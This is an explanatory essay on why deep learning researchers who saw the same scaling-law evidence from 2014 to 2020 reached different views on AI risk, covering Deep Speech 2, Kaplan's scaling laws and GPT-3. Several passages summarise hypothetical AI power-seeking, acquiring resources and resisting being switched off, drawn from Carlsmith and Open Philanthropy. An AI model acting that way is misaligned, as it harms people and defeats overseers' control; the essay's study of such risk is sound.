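# Deep learning researchers who saw the same scaling trends without becoming alarmed

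## The people, and the steps from a scaling trend to alarm

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, on large amounts of data. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers in the field saw their systems improve steadily as they used more data, larger networks and more computing power. Some came to expect very powerful AI and to fear it. Others who were just as expert saw much of the same evidence, but either expected the improvement to stop short of human ability or thought ordinary engineering could handle any danger.

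Dario Amodei and Andrew Ng saw the same scaling trend at the same laboratory but reacted differently. Amodei joined the Chinese search company Baidu in late 2014 and worked under Ng, its chief scientist. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), which Ng co-wrote, reported that the errors of Baidu's speech recogniser fell in a regular way as its training data grew. In September 2015 Ng told Harris (2015), in *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*, that growth in computing power and data drove much of the progress in machine learning, a view he called "an unpopular opinion in academia". He compared big computers to a rocket engine and data to its fuel. In the same interview he called the talk of superintelligence overblown. Amodei drew the opposite lesson and has spent much of his career since on the dangers of advanced AI.

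### Neural networks, training and scaling

The units of a neural network are called neurons, though Ng told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that each is only a very simple mathematical function, loosely inspired by the brain. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed rule. In Deep Speech 2, the rule turned negative sums into 0 and sums above 20 into 20, and left the rest unchanged. Units in one layer pass their outputs to units in the next.

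Training sets a network's weights. In speech recognition, the computer runs an audio clip through the network, compares the output with the correct transcript, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over millions of clips. This is supervised learning, because people have labelled each example with the right answer. In self-supervised learning, which earlier texts often call unsupervised learning, a model learns without human labels by predicting parts of its data from other parts, such as the next word from the words before it.

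Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Training one Deep Speech 2 model took tens of exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> operations), or three to six weeks on one graphics processor.

A scaling trend is the steady improvement of a system as its training data, size or computing power grows. With 120 hours of recorded speech, the Baidu network had a word error rate of 29.23% on ordinary recordings. With 1,200 hours the rate was 13.80%, and with 12,000 hours it was 8.46%. A scaling law is a formula that fits such a trend and predicts the error at larger scale. Usually it is a power law,

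E = a · D<sup>−b</sup>,

where E is the error, D the amount of data, and a and b are constants fitted to the measurements. Amodei and colleagues put the fall at about 40% for every tenfold increase in data, which makes b roughly 0.22. The fit is loose, since the first tenfold increase cut errors by 53% and the second by 39%. A power law also leaves room for two moods. The error keeps falling, but each further cut of 40% costs ten times as much data as the last.

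### The people

Amodei came to the field from biophysics. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of his career, he earned a doctorate in that subject at Princeton and worked at Baidu, Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, the AI company he runs. Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning, and co-founded OpenAI in 2015, where he was chief scientist until 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's November 2024 *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei says Sutskever may have been the first person to believe that scaling up would work in every area.

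Ng taught machine learning at Stanford, helped create the Google Brain research group and was Baidu's chief scientist from 2014 to 2017. Yann LeCun worked on neural networks from the 1980s, when few others took them seriously. He became head of Facebook's AI research in 2013 and later chief AI scientist of its parent company, Meta, while remaining a professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom later became alarmed. Jerome Pesenti took charge of AI at Facebook in 2018, so he saw the later part of the trend from inside a company that could afford to scale up its own models.

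### Five steps

Alarm, as the word applies to these researchers, is the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that this calls for action now. No error curve leads there by itself. At least five claims have to hold:

1. The scaling trend continues well beyond the range that anyone has measured.
2. Its continuation leads to general human-level ability, and not just to better speech recognition or better translation.
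3. This happens fairly soon.
4. Such systems are dangerous by default, that is, unless people make a special effort to make them safe.
5. Acting now would help.

The fourth claim usually rests on instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and staying switched on. In an early write-up on AI risk, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy described the worry that an advanced agent with a limited, harmless-looking goal might seek vast resources, including ones people need, because more resources would help it meet the goal more fully. The agent could do this without misunderstanding its instructions or wishing anyone harm.

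The best-known argument of this kind is in Carlsmith (2021). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them. Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised this to more than 10%. Multiplying probabilities in this way helps explain disagreement. Someone who gives 80% to each of the five claims listed above, assuming the ones before it are true, ends up with 33% for all five together, while someone who gives each 60% ends up with 8%. The two would not seem very far apart on any single claim, and neither has rejected one outright. Someone who arrives at 8% might still be alarmed, since Carlsmith found a 5% chance disturbing.

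Researchers have stopped at each of the five steps. One respondent to the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) doubted the first, arguing that the same reasoning applied to Moore's law would eventually yield transistors smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which known physics no longer works. Ng objected to the second step in 2015, saying that nearly all the value came from supervised learning, which he thought was too narrow to lead to superintelligence. On the third, Stanford GSB (2017) reported him as saying that AI might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did. LeCun rejects the fourth, arguing in *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 TIME interview, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. On the fifth, the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes Ng as saying that evil AI is so far away "that I don't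 know how to productively work on that".

Two of these positions come up often enough to need names. People who hold the limits view think that scaling existing methods will stop short of human-level intelligence, for technical or economic reasons, so they reject step 1 or step 2. People who hold the no-special-danger view reject step 4, because they think ordinary engineering can make even human-level AI safe, whenever it arrives. The two views are easy to confuse because both lead to calm, and some people hold both. LeCun told TIME that bigger models trained on more data would not reach human intelligence, and also that safety was a hard engineering problem of the kind that aircraft designers had solved for jets. If scaling had reached human-level ability, he would still have had the second reason not to worry.

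A few people fit neither label. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to match humans by 2040 and surpass them by 2050, and he welcomed the prospect, seeing robots as humanity's heirs. His forecast was more dramatic than most alarmed researchers would have given, but he disagreed with them about whether the outcome was bad. Most people in the debate take for granted that losing power to machines would be a catastrophe, but Carlsmith makes this a separate premise.

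One objection to arguing by steps is that a listener can reject a single step and dismiss the whole argument. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead asks how humanity could survive. It considers four ways: science hits a barrier, people ban the research, powerful systems turn out to have goals that leave us alone, or we reliably catch and disable any whose goals do not. The first is close to the limits view, and the last two are versions of the no-special-danger view. The paper argues that each faces serious difficulties, so a sceptic who wants to rule out any significant risk needs a great deal of confidence in some of them. That seems a fair demand on anyone who calls the danger negligible. It has less force against a researcher who stops at step 3 or 5, because the paper considers a span of thousands of years, and a person can grant that AI may eventually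 be deadly and still see nothing useful to do about it in 2015.

The measurements are much stronger evidence on some of the five steps than on others. A table of speech errors is direct evidence on the first, weak evidence on the second and third, and almost no evidence on whether a capable machine would be dangerous. Amodei's reasoning connected the steps. *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, by Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2017), records Amodei's view that researchers had made far more progress on prediction and action than on specifying complicated goals. He thought that if human-level AI needed only extensions of existing methods "and a lot of scaling", work on goals would have less time to catch up and the risk would be much higher. A continuing trend therefore gave him a reason to worry about safety. Someone who thought goals were easy to specify could accept the same forecast without seeing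 it as a reason to worry.

### Four candidate explanations

The researchers may have started from different priors. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence. To update it by Bayes' rule, they multiply the odds in favour of the claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that scaling existing methods will reach human-level ability, and a new result is three times likelier if the claim is true. A researcher with a prior of 30% has odds of 3 to 7, which become 9 to 7, or about 56%. A colleague with a prior of 2% has odds of 2 to 98, which become 6 to 98, or about 6%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, but only the first now thinks the claim is more likely than not.

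Such gaps should narrow. After four independent results of that strength, the first researcher would be at 97% and the second at 62%. But successive points on one curve are not independent, so a decade of steady improvement may count for much less than it seems to. Amodei's starting point may have been unusual. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that around 2005 he had read Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts superhuman machines, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on their dangers, though it all looked far away to him then. Open Philanthropy records that in 2013, before he had seen any of Baidu's results, he met the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He therefore knew the argument for step 4 before he had evidence for step 1, though he may not have believed it.

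Another possible explanation is that people interpreted the same results differently. Suppose two people both give a claim a 30% chance of being true. If one thinks a result is three times as likely if the claim is true, that person moves to 56%, while the other, who thinks the result equally likely either way, stays at 30%. Amodei favours something like this account. He told Patel that other researchers were looking "vertically instead of horizontally", each at the problem in front of them and not at the pattern across problems. He also said that he did not really know why people differed, and that his own obsession with scaling may have been random.

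Incentives could also play a part, since people find it easier to believe what suits their employer or their career. LeCun told TIME that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent". The same suspicion applies to Amodei, who now sells the product of scaling and whose company presents itself as the careful one. Incentives can also affect what a person notices in the first place. Baidu gave Amodei a great deal of data and many processors and asked him to build the best speech recogniser he could, whereas a postdoc, he told Patel, has to come up with an idea that seems clever and new. University researchers don't build a reputation by reporting that an old network works better when it is bigger.

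The remaining possible explanation is unequal access to results. Of the 11,940 hours of English speech used to train Deep Speech 2, 8,600 came from Baidu's internal collections, so an outsider could have read about the top end of the curve but could not easily have reproduced it. This may help to explain why academics were slower to believe in scale than people in a few company laboratories. It does little to explain why Amodei and Ng differed, since they had the same data.

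### A small and selected sample

This account relies on a handful of people who are included because they are famous. In May 2015 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complained in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post, that press articles kept quoting "the same couple of cherry-picked AI researchers", naming Ng and LeCun. He responded with his own selection of eminent researchers who did take the risk seriously, including Moravec. He also doubted that the two sides disagreed as much as the press suggested. The sceptics he read mostly said that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning research would be foolish, and the leaders of the worried camp agreed with both points.

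Deep Speech 2 has 34 authors, and the comparison of Amodei with Ng covers only two of them. Much of what we know about Amodei's thinking at Baidu also comes from interviews he gave in 2023 and 2024, after scaling had made him well known. Researchers whose hunches about scale led to nothing don't get asked how they formed them. Kaufman (jefftk) interviewed less famous people in the summer of 2017 and sorted what he heard into three main views in his *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017). He attributed to most machine learning researchers the view that human-level AI was too far off for anyone to tell what it would be like, or to make progress on its safety yet.

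## What the scaling measurements of 2014 to 2020 showed and left open

Researchers were fitting formulas to scaling trends two decades before Amodei joined Baidu. In 1993 a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where LeCun then worked, had to decide whether to train a new network for reading handwritten digits, which would take three weeks of computer time. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues trained it on smaller sets, drew a curve through three points and used it to predict the error after training on the full 60,000 digits. The predicted error was less than half the old network's, so they ran the full training, and the actual error was close to the prediction. LeCun had built the old network, LeNet, with several colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Learning Curves*, so he was almost certainly familiar with the idea when it came back in the 2010s.

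### A power law with a floor

The Bell Labs formula adds one term to the simple power law:

E = E<sub>0</sub> + a · D<sup>−b</sup>.

E is still the error and D the amount of training data. The new term, E<sub>0</sub>, is the irreducible error, which remains however much data the network gets. Some of it comes from the task, since a sloppy 4 can look exactly like a 9 and some labels are wrong. Some can come from a network that is too simple for the task. The exponent b sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks as D grows.

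Cortes and colleagues had a way to estimate the error floor early. As the training set grows, the error on new examples falls towards the floor, while the error on the training examples rises towards it at about the same rate. The midpoint between the two is therefore a fair estimate of the floor long before either error reaches it. When the team compared three tasks, the harder ones had higher floors and smaller exponents, which no theory of the time explained.

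### Images, speech and text in 2017

By 2017 processors and image networks had been growing for five years, but most researchers still trained on ImageNet, a set of about a million labelled photographs. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used an internal Google collection of 300 million images instead. An algorithm had labelled the images from web signals, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The team trained the same 101-layer network on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the whole set, then adapted each version to other tasks, such as finding objects in a scene. Each rough tripling of the data raised the score by about the same number of points. On one standard test of object detection, the network trained on the full collection scored 36.7 out of 100, compared with 34.3 for the one trained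 on ImageNet. Training on the full collection for two months on 50 graphics processors completed only four of the roughly ten passes through the data that the full schedule called for.

Sun and colleagues wrote that there was still a lot to gain from more data, but that exponential increases in data brought "modest" gains. They had asked several other researchers what to expect, and the usual answer was that more data would help, but by less as the dataset grew. The measurements matched that expectation, so few people had a reason to revise their forecasts.

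Later that year, a team at Baidu tested whether the trend, which the company's speech researchers already knew from their own field, held in others. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) covered translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character of a text), image classification and speech recognition. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. For each area, the team shuffled a large training set and took samples from it, each about twice the size of the last. At every size they searched for the best-performing network, so that a network too small for its data would not flatten the curve.

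In all four areas, error fell as a power law as training data grew. Most of the exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas theorists had usually predicted 0.5 or 1. Better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, so each gave a one-time gain, while adding data kept reducing error. Two quite different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and so did two kinds of speech network.

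Hestness and colleagues could demonstrate an error floor only in toy problems and did not reach one on any real task, so nobody knew how low the errors could go. The errors of the largest networks drifted above the fitted line. The team attributed this to poor tuning, and retuning the language models usually closed much of the gap. Someone who expected limits could have taken the same drift for the start of a plateau.

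### The arithmetic of small exponents

Halving the part of the error above the floor takes 2<sup>1/b</sup> times as much data, where b is the exponent. That is about 7 times as much data for an exponent of 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much for 0.07. The Baidu fits below have no floor term, so the last column refers to the whole error.

| What Hestness and colleagues measured | Exponent b | Data needed to halve it |
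|---|---|---|
| Images: right label missing from the top five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
| Images: first guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech: wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation: wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Text: loss in predicting characters | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Text: loss in predicting words | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

The speech exponent is larger than the roughly 0.22 that the earlier Deep Speech 2 figures imply. Deep Speech 2 kept the network size fixed while the data grew, and it measured word errors instead of character errors.

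Suppose a system makes mistakes on 10% of cases after a million training examples and cannot get below 2% however much data it has. With an exponent of 0.35, its error reaches 6% after about 7 million examples and 4% after about 53 million. With an exponent of 0.07, it needs 20 billion examples to reach 6% and 400 trillion to reach 4%. Both curves are regular, and both become straight lines on logarithmic axes once the 2% floor is subtracted. An engineer working on speech could find such a line encouraging, because a company can collect ten times as many recordings, while an engineer working on text could conclude that large improvements would take an impractical amount of data. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy".

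At Facebook, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs, nearly twelve times as many images as Google had used. One such run took about 22 days on 336 processors. Accuracy again rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by the same factor, and larger networks gained more from each increase. The best network named the right category for 85.4% of the images in ImageNet's standard test, compared with 79.8% for the same type of network trained on ImageNet alone.

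But the gains weakened between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images, even on tests where accuracy had plenty of room to rise. Mahajan and colleagues, who worked for the same company as LeCun, thought larger networks might help. They also suggested that choosing hashtags to suit the task could be "much more fruitful" than adding more images.

### Language models in 2020

OpenAI concentrated on text, where Baidu had found the smallest exponents. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one. Most were Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3. Amodei guided the project, and Sutskever commented on drafts. The team measured the loss, the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds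 to giving the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 1.7 to about 18%.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) tested networks with 768 to 1.5 billion weights, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. The loss fell as a power law in each quantity, with an exponent of 0.076 for the number of weights, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for training compute spent as efficiently as possible. Doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5%. Ten times the compute cut it by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The best use of ten times the compute was to train a network about five times larger on about twice the data.

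The compute trend held while compute grew by a factor of 100 million, a far longer range than any of the earlier studies covered. That made it the best evidence so far for step 1 of the argument for alarm, the claim that the trend continues. These formulas also set no lower limit on the loss, but Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it must level off eventually, because nobody can predict every next word. Their formulas also contradicted one another at larger scale. Efficient training called for so little extra text that the loss forecast from compute would fall below the lowest loss forecast for that amount of text. The two forecasts crossed at about a trillion weights, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though the numbers of weights and tokens could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. In this paper, which Amodei had guided, Kaplan and colleagues treated the crossing as an estimate of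 where one kind of scaling would stop, and conjectured that a model at that point would have learned everything that text could reliably teach it.

Four months later, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which Amodei and Sutskever co-authored. The paper described eight networks, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. The loss continued to follow the power law over a further hundredfold increase in compute, with little or no deviation.

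GPT-3 could also take on many new tasks when given a few worked examples in its input, with no further training. In this way it correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test, more than systems trained specially for the test that also had to answer without looking anything up. People who tried to tell its short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Participants in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

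### From error to ability

Researchers could forecast a model's loss from the scaling curve, but not how much its performance on each task would improve. The formula for network size predicts a fall in loss of about 18% between Brown and colleagues' second-largest network, with 13 billion weights, and GPT-3. Over the same step, accuracy rose from under 10% to 80% on three-digit addition and from about 50% to 100% on two-digit addition. Trivia scores rose smoothly with size. None of the networks could restore a word spelled backwards, and GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether two sentences used a word in the same sense.

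One reason is that the loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and the answers to sums are a tiny part of that text. The scoring of a test can also turn a gradual improvement into a jump. If a network gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 46% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about 10% of the time. At 93% per digit, that rises to about 80%. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of something similar a few months earlier under the motto "more is different". They compared the loss to the output of an economy, which grows smoothly and doesn't show which inventions are behind the growth.

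Because of this gap, a falling loss does not establish step 2, that more scaling leads to general human-level ability, and a slow fall does not refute it. Brown and colleagues describe critics who drew too strong a conclusion from slow progress on one test, predicting the last word of a passage. Doubling the size of a model had recently raised the best score by only 1.5%, and the critics concluded that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the previous best by 8 points, and by 18 points when its input included examples of the format.

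"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, says in its limitations section that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", because such training treats every word as equally important and gives a model no contact with the physical world. It proposes adding goals learned from people, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other kinds of data such as images. LeCun would probably have agreed about the limits, although he was less enthusiastic about GPT-3 itself. Amodei and Sutskever co-wrote the paper, so doubts about pure prediction cannot explain why some researchers were alarmed and others were calm. They may have differed more over how hard it would be to add what was missing.

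### Why the curves could not measure danger

The scaling trends in these papers were measured on tests with a right answer, such as a digit, a transcript or the next word. A harmless system and a dangerous one could get the same score. Step 4, the claim that capable systems are dangerous by default, is about systems that pursue goals. Testing it would require a system that acts over time and a record of the means it chooses, but the networks in these studies only labelled things or predicted text.

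Brown and colleagues came closest to measuring harm. They found that GPT-3 was more likely to follow an occupation with a word for a man than a word for a woman for 83% of the 388 occupations they tested. Since GPT-2's release in 2019, they had watched forums where people discuss disinformation and malware, and had seen few experiments with language models and no successful uses. Biased text and misuse by people are real harms, but these findings are little evidence about whether a more capable machine would seek resources or resist being switched off. Brown and colleagues do mention that useful assistants might need to take "goal-directed actions rather than just making predictions", and step 4 is about systems of that kind.

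A researcher's opinion on step 4 therefore had to come from outside the measurements, from general arguments or from experience with other technologies.

### Who could see the results

Several of the published papers relied on private data. Google's 300 million images came from its search business. Mahajan and colleagues complained that outsiders could not inspect that collection, then admitted that nobody outside Facebook could replicate their own results either. Hestness and colleagues used public data for everything except speech, though few university groups could have used 50 years of processor time to check the results. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

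People inside these companies also saw the trends first. Baidu's speech team had its curve about two years before Hestness and colleagues showed that the pattern was general. OpenAI has tracked the loss of its models privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and released its figures only in November 2026. But this head start cannot explain much of the disagreement after January 2020, when anyone could read the main result, and it explains very little about LeCun and Pesenti, whose company had run the largest of the image experiments.

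### What has changed since 2020

Researchers have since revised parts of the 2020 laws. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the old advice to put most extra compute into larger networks with the development of very large models such as GPT-3. A DeepMind study overturned that advice in 2022, finding that network size and data should grow in about equal proportion. The loss itself has gone on falling. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in training better predictors is still the key to understanding advances in AI. (Perplexity is the loss in another form, e<sup>L</sup>, where L is the loss.)

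Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released figures suggesting that calculations based on halving the loss were a poor guide to what text models would be able to do. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss on a private collection of computer code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it had fallen by less than a quarter, to about 0.76.

Better prediction was only one cause of the models' growing capability. Companies also put increasing amounts of compute into reinforcement learning after the first stage of training, and they built reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer. Kaplan (2026) returned to the subject as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan writes that the loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage but does not depend on the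 reinforcement learning that follows. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have about the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the pace of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became prominent. In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress does not depend on better prediction. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the overall capability of the best such models. Ivanov was unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models. As Brown and colleagues had expected, pure prediction had to be supplemented with other methods, and much of what was added was the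 reinforcement learning they had proposed in 2020.

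## Amodei and Sutskever compared with the colleagues who saw the same results

If the scaling measurements were enough to settle the question, people in the same laboratory should have reached the same conclusion. Two cases allow a check. Amodei worked on a speech recogniser with Ng and the computer engineer Greg Diamos at Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley. Sutskever built two landmark systems with four co-authors, first at the University of Toronto and then at Google. Both cases resemble a natural experiment, in which circumstances happen to hold one factor equal and researchers look at what still differs. Here the colleagues had nearly the same evidence, but they also differed in their training, duties and reading.

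### The Baidu laboratory

Ng took over Baidu's AI research in May 2014, with a budget of $100 million according to Big Technology's 2025 profile of Amodei. He told MIT Technology Review that he would choose projects with the potential to significantly influence the lives of at least 100 million people. Speech recognition was an obvious candidate. The Next Platform reports that Adam Coates, who led the research, and Bryan Catanzaro, who came from the chip maker Nvidia, applied supercomputing methods to it. They started with no infrastructure and had a working recogniser in a few months.

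Amodei applied to Baidu from Stanford, where he was studying proteins in and around tumours. The team was unsure how to judge a biologist, but Diamos read some of his code, thought he must be an amazingly good programmer, and urged the others to hire him. Amodei started in November 2014. He wanted AI to work because he thought it would take hundreds or thousands of researchers to understand biology, and AI seemed to him the only technology that could do their work.

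The scaling trend appeared during routine engineering. In an interview published by Connected Social Media, Diamos recalls that Jesse Engel, a materials scientist by training, ran "sweeps", training the system many times with different settings. One plot seemed to show accuracy rising with network size and the amount of recorded speech, along a curve that a very simple equation could fit.

Amodei was running similar experiments, which he described to Patel as "just fiddling with some dials". He added layers, trained for longer, and watched how long the network took to overfit, or memorise its examples instead of learning from them. He also tried adding new data and repeating it fewer times. The patterns were very consistent, but he did not know this was unusual and assumed it was a fact about speech.

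Diamos wanted to know whether the pattern was real. After the speech project succeeded, he inherited a group of about 40 researchers and had to decide what they should work on. They spent about a year trying to reproduce Engel's result and to find a case where it failed. They tested image recognition, other speech recognisers, and language models, which speech systems at the time used as a kind of spell check. They also consulted experts in machine learning theory. The pattern held in every test, and the work became the 2017 paper by Hestness and colleagues.

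Amodei had left Baidu before that paper came out. He spent ten months at Google Brain and joined OpenAI in 2016, so he probably missed most of the year of testing. The evidence that he, Ng and Diamos shared at Baidu was mainly about speech.

### What Diamos, Ng and Amodei concluded

Diamos describes the result as "a repeatable recipe for intelligence" and the most amazing thing he has seen in his life. He expects systems to gain many more human abilities, and perhaps some beyond human reach, as long as people keep supplying data and computing power. He says the team understood the implications and that Amodei in particular "really got it". Diamos went on to build computing infrastructure and co-founded the industry group MLCommons and the AI company Lamini.

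In that interview Diamos talks about giving everyone "superpowers" and does not mention danger, but it was a short podcast about business technology, so his silence is only weak evidence that he was calm. He accepts that the trend continues and that it leads to general ability, the first two steps towards alarm, about as fully as Amodei does. Jack Clark, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic with him, told Big Technology that anyone who assumes the technology will become as smart as a person "can't help but be concerned" about safety. Diamos may be a counterexample, and Hans Moravec, who expected robots to surpass people and welcomed it, certainly is.

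Ng was more skeptical than Diamos. He trusted data and computing power, but thought supervised learning was too narrow to lead to superintelligence. He told Harris in 2015 that people also learn in other ways, for which "we just haven't figured out the right ideas yet". He guessed that fears of superintelligence had just peaked, but said he might be wrong.

Ng put it more strongly in a 2016 Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, where he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. He saw no realistic path by which AI could threaten humanity, and thought the fear was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". He was more concerned about job losses, a problem he said AI's creators had a responsibility to help solve.

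The Mars comparison concerns timing (step 3 of the argument) and whether acting now would help (step 5). Ng's technical reason, the need for labelled data, concerns step 2. It was a serious objection at the time, since each further 40% cut in Baidu's speech errors took about ten times as much transcribed speech. An engineer could fully accept that trend and still doubt that it led to general intelligence.

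Ng knew that the objection would be much weaker if machines could learn well from unlabelled data. In the Quora answer, he called unsupervised learning exciting because so much more data was available for it, and said that everyone hoped for a breakthrough but nobody could predict when one would come.

Amodei told Patel that he had already believed in next-word prediction in the abstract, and that Alec Radford's work on GPT-1 in 2018 convinced him. GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model, learned from unlabelled text. With a little extra training, it could do many other language tasks, which made it "sort of halfway to everywhere". By 2020, GPT-3 had largely removed the limit Ng had named, the narrowness of supervised learning. Ng still did not become alarmed, so that limit was probably not his only reason for calm.

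Amodei says he reached his view gradually between 2014 and 2017. After speech, he saw the same pattern in Dota, a video game that OpenAI taught its systems to play, and in robotics. Many people took robotics as a counterexample because it had made little progress. Amodei thought this was because robot data was hard to collect, and he found that performance followed the same pattern within the data he had.

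Amodei's concern about safety also dates from these years. At Google, he worried about the technology's capacity for harm and co-wrote a 2016 paper on how AI systems might misbehave, and his first work at OpenAI was on safety. He was working on the subject at least two years before GPT-1 and about four before OpenAI published its scaling laws, so those results could have made his concern more urgent but cannot have been its origin. He gave a different order of events in 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that he and his future co-founders recognised the power of scaling in 2019 and 2020, and then had a "second realization" that they needed to build such an important technology well. That may be a fair account of why they founded Anthropic.

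### Sutskever's belief in large networks

Sutskever believed in scale before Amodei entered the field. He told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that he formed this view during his doctorate, while working with James Martens on a method for training networks. He concluded from that work that a very large, deep network trained on a lot of data will "almost necessarily succeed".

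In January 2015, Sutskever argued in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* that a ten-layer network should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, such as recognising a face or an object, if it is large enough and has the right weights. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, or about ten times in a tenth of a second, so whatever the brain does in that time takes about ten steps in sequence. A ten-layer network also performs ten steps in sequence. He added that the network shouldn't need to be impossibly large, because the brain isn't.

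Sutskever admitted that real neurons might be more powerful than artificial ones. The argument also shows only that suitable weights exist. He relied on experience for the claim that training would find them, but that experience included a failure. He had trained networks to solve the parity problem, which is to tell whether the number of ones in a string of binary digits is odd or even, for strings of 25 and 29 digits, but never managed it for 31. The argument also covers only what people can do in an instant, which leaves out most planning and long reasoning.

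AlexNet came out of this belief. Sutskever says he worked to show that a large enough network could basically solve vision, together with Alex Krizhevsky, a fellow student who had written extremely fast code for running image networks on graphics processors. Geoffrey Hinton, their supervisor and the paper's third author, has called Sutskever the main impetus for the project, according to the host of Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). At Google, Sutskever then worked with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le on sequence-to-sequence learning, a 2014 method in which one network processes a sentence and another produces its translation.

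Sutskever's colleagues knew his opinion well. In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, another deep learning researcher recalled that Sutskever "keeps saying, bigger is better". The speaker agreed that nobody had yet found the limits, but expected obstacles that size alone would not overcome.

In 2015 Sutskever saw the same obstacle as Ng. His overview recommended a large, high-quality set of labelled examples, and he used a 1984 result by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant to estimate how large it had to be. If a learning system chooses among N possible functions, its error on the training examples will be close to its error on new ones once the number of examples exceeds log N by a small factor. A network with W weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take at most 2<sup>32W</sup> forms, so it needs somewhat more than 32W examples. If only four bits of each weight matter, 4W may be nearly enough.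 By that count, a network with a billion weights would need about four billion labelled examples. Unsupervised learning would avoid the need for labels, but Sutskever called it "completely mysterious and incomprehensible".

He differed from Ng in how long he expected the mystery to last. In August 2015 he told Beyer that unsupervised learning had no important application yet, but that he was convinced the explanation was "right under our noses". He argued that people clearly learn without labels, since a child in class does not work through long lists of inputs and correct outputs. He expected an "unimaginable explosion" of applications once researchers understood how to make machines learn this way.

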